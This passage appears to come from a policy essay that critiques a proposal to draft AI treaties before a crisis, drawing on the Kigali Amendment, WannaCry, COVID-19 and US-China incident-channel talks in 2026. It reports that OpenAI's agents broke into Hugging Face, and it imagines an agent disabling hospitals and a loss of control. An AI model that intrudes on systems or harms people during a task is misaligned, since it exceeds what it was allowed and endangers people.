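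The first requirement is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If the United States and China cannot agree on AI obligations before a crisis, they cannot agree on the core of a treaty before one either. The paper responds that drafting a treaty does not bind anyone, and that states can leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty for later. That is plausible for a duty to warn, but for a treaty that restricts models, those are most of the questions worth negotiating.

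### How much of the Kigali draft survived

The paper's example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used mainly in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a full US-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, which sped up agreement on protecting the ozone layer. In fact, the amendment was mainly meant to limit global warming, because HFCs do little damage to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

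The United States, Canada and Mexico first proposed an HFC amendment in 2009 and submitted revised versions in the following years. By 2015 India, the European Union and a group of island states had put forward rival texts. The table compares the 2015 North American proposal with the amendment governments adopted. The adopted amendment gave a few former Soviet states a slower start than other developed countries.

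| Provision | Proposal, 2015 | Adopted text, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries: first cut | 10 percent in 2019 | 10 percent in 2019 |
| Developed countries: final cut | 85 percent by 2036 | 85 percent by 2036 |
| Developing countries: freeze | 2021 | 2024 or 2028, depending on the group |
| Developing countries: years used as the baseline | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 or 2024–2026 |
| Developing countries: final cut | 85 percent by 2046 | 80 percent by 2045 or 85 percent by 2047 |

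Negotiators kept the draft's basic design and its timetable for developed countries, with small changes to the intermediate steps. They rewrote the terms for developing countries, whose use of HFCs was growing fastest. The later baselines matter a good deal, because a country that measures its cuts from a higher starting point can keep using more. The comparison probably overstates how well the draft anticipated the final terms, since its sponsors had already revised it several times by 2015.

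The Kigali Amendment is therefore some evidence that a draft can settle the structure of an agreement and leave negotiators free to bargain over who does what by when. It is weak evidence about emergencies, because no sudden disaster brought the governments together, seven years passed between the first proposal and adoption, and the amendment took effect only in January 2019. It also amended a treaty that already had reporting rules, a compliance procedure and a fund to help developing countries, and no such treaty exists for AI.

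Chernobyl, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention only briefly, looks like a better example for their argument. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject the year before, so negotiators had something to work from. But the convention mostly requires states to share information, which is much easier to accept than a limit on what they may build.

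### Three crises and four conditions

The paper compares the international responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. It attributes the success of the response to the financial crisis to four conditions: harm to all the major powers at once, existing institutions, agreement on what had gone wrong, and concentrated authority.

| Condition | Financial crisis | WannaCry | COVID-19 |
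|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | Banks failed and credit froze in all major economies | Random damage in about 100 countries | Worldwide, but governments put national interests first |
| Existing institutions | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | A new cyber agency in Britain; no international body in charge | WHO, already weakened and unable to enforce |
| Agreement on the cause | Contagion between banks was well understood | A known software flaw | Disputed origins and politicised expertise |
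| Concentrated authority | Emergency financial powers | Technical experts, mainly within countries | Each country decided for itself |
| International result | A stronger G20, the Financial Stability Board, Basel III capital rules | Very little | A Pandemic Agreement with key parts missing or non-binding |

The reforms after 2008 included the kind of trigger that AI planners are looking for. Regulators score banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and a score above a set threshold automatically brings closer supervision and higher capital requirements. The domestic US rescue had no such trigger.

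WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers within a day. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. Some English hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web domain. The attack cost the health service £92 million, and Britain centralised its response to cyber emergencies afterwards.

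The paper's summary also credits WannaCry with helping to clarify what states may not do in cyberspace. But UN experts had drawn up the relevant norms by 2015, two years before the attack, according to one of the paper's footnotes. The attack therefore did not produce those norms, though it may have given them more weight.

### Do the conditions explain anything?

Wilkinson and colleagues chose the three cases because they differed in impact and style of response. This is a reasonable way to find ideas, and they do not claim that their study is comprehensive, but it cannot show that the four conditions caused the success. Only the financial crisis met all four, and it was the only clear international success, so any other feature unique to it could explain that success equally well. For example, governments may have succeeded because they could do a lot about a banking crisis quickly with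 money.

The conditions are also easier to recognise once the outcome is known. Shared harm does not distinguish the financial crisis from the pandemic very well, since COVID-19 hit every major power, while China's economy kept growing fast in 2009 as the American and European economies shrank. WHO existed long before the pandemic and had binding health regulations. The paper discounts WHO because it could not enforce those regulations, but the Financial Stability Board cannot force countries to comply either. The US Treasury changed its remedy for the financial crisis within ten days of getting the money from Congress, which casts doubt on how much agreement there was about the cause.

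"Success" here mostly means that new rules appeared, not that they were good. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that the success of the 2008 response is disputed. One reason they want more governments involved in drafting beforehand is that poorer countries had little say in that response.

A fairer test would score an event on the four conditions before its consequences are known. The Hugging Face attack would have scored badly because the known damage was limited, no international body was responsible, and the source was unknown at first. That score would have predicted little international change, but the United States and China agreed on an incident channel about ten weeks later. This is only weak evidence against the paper, because an incident channel is much weaker than a binding treaty and the two governments had started discussing a channel before the attack.

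### A crisis may divide states

An AI crisis could make governments more suspicious of each other, as COVID-19 did. If an agent built by a Chinese company disabled hospitals in Texas, American officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and Chinese officials might refuse to release logs that could prove negligence or reveal trade secrets. Each government would then have a reason to speed up its own AI programme. A treaty drafted beforehand would not reduce that suspicion, and if one side had written it, the other might see the crisis as a pretext for imposing it.

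Wilkinson and colleagues recommend joint attribution, in which several countries investigate an incident together and announce who was responsible. This works best among allies, who already trust each other's evidence. Rivals might get further with a narrower promise to preserve logs and let technical staff from both sides examine an agreed part of them. This promise would be useful even if the governments never agreed on who was to blame.

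A prepared text may also be designed for the wrong event, as Britain's influenza strategy was in 2020. Modules reduce this risk only for the kinds of crisis the drafters anticipated. A red line around one dangerous capability could be out of date by the time a crisis came. Frightened governments may also adopt a text simply because it is ready, and treaties are hard to undo. A sunset clause would make such a mistake easier to correct.

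These objections apply more strongly to restrictions than to drafting itself. Writing a notification agreement takes little effort and commits nobody until governments sign it. Having one seems unlikely to make a crisis worse.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China discussed AI dangers at a high level in California in 2023, and a US delegation went to Switzerland the next year hoping to set up an emergency channel. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". Even so, in November 2024 both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control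 of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Apparently, a frightening demonstration was enough to restart them without a disaster. The first AI dialogue took place during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

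On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both a day later, using "AI" instead of "SI". The announcements promised another exchange in November, but did not define an incident, specify what each side would share or give a date for opening the channel.

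Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It is unclear whether officials held a separate technical session. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this.

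Trump then announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

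Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that a channel could work only if each government first had rules at home that made its large AI developers disclose serious incidents. The two sides would also have to settle how grave an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Like the reporting laws that apply only after harm has occurred, a threshold based on such harm could miss a loss of control that had done little damage so far.

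The United States does not yet meet the first of Triolo's requirements, because federal incident reporting is still voluntary. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead of Hugging Face in July, American officials could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI traced the attack and chose to tell them. China might well have detected the intrusion first, but the channel would still have given Chinese officials someone to ask before they decided the attack was deliberate.
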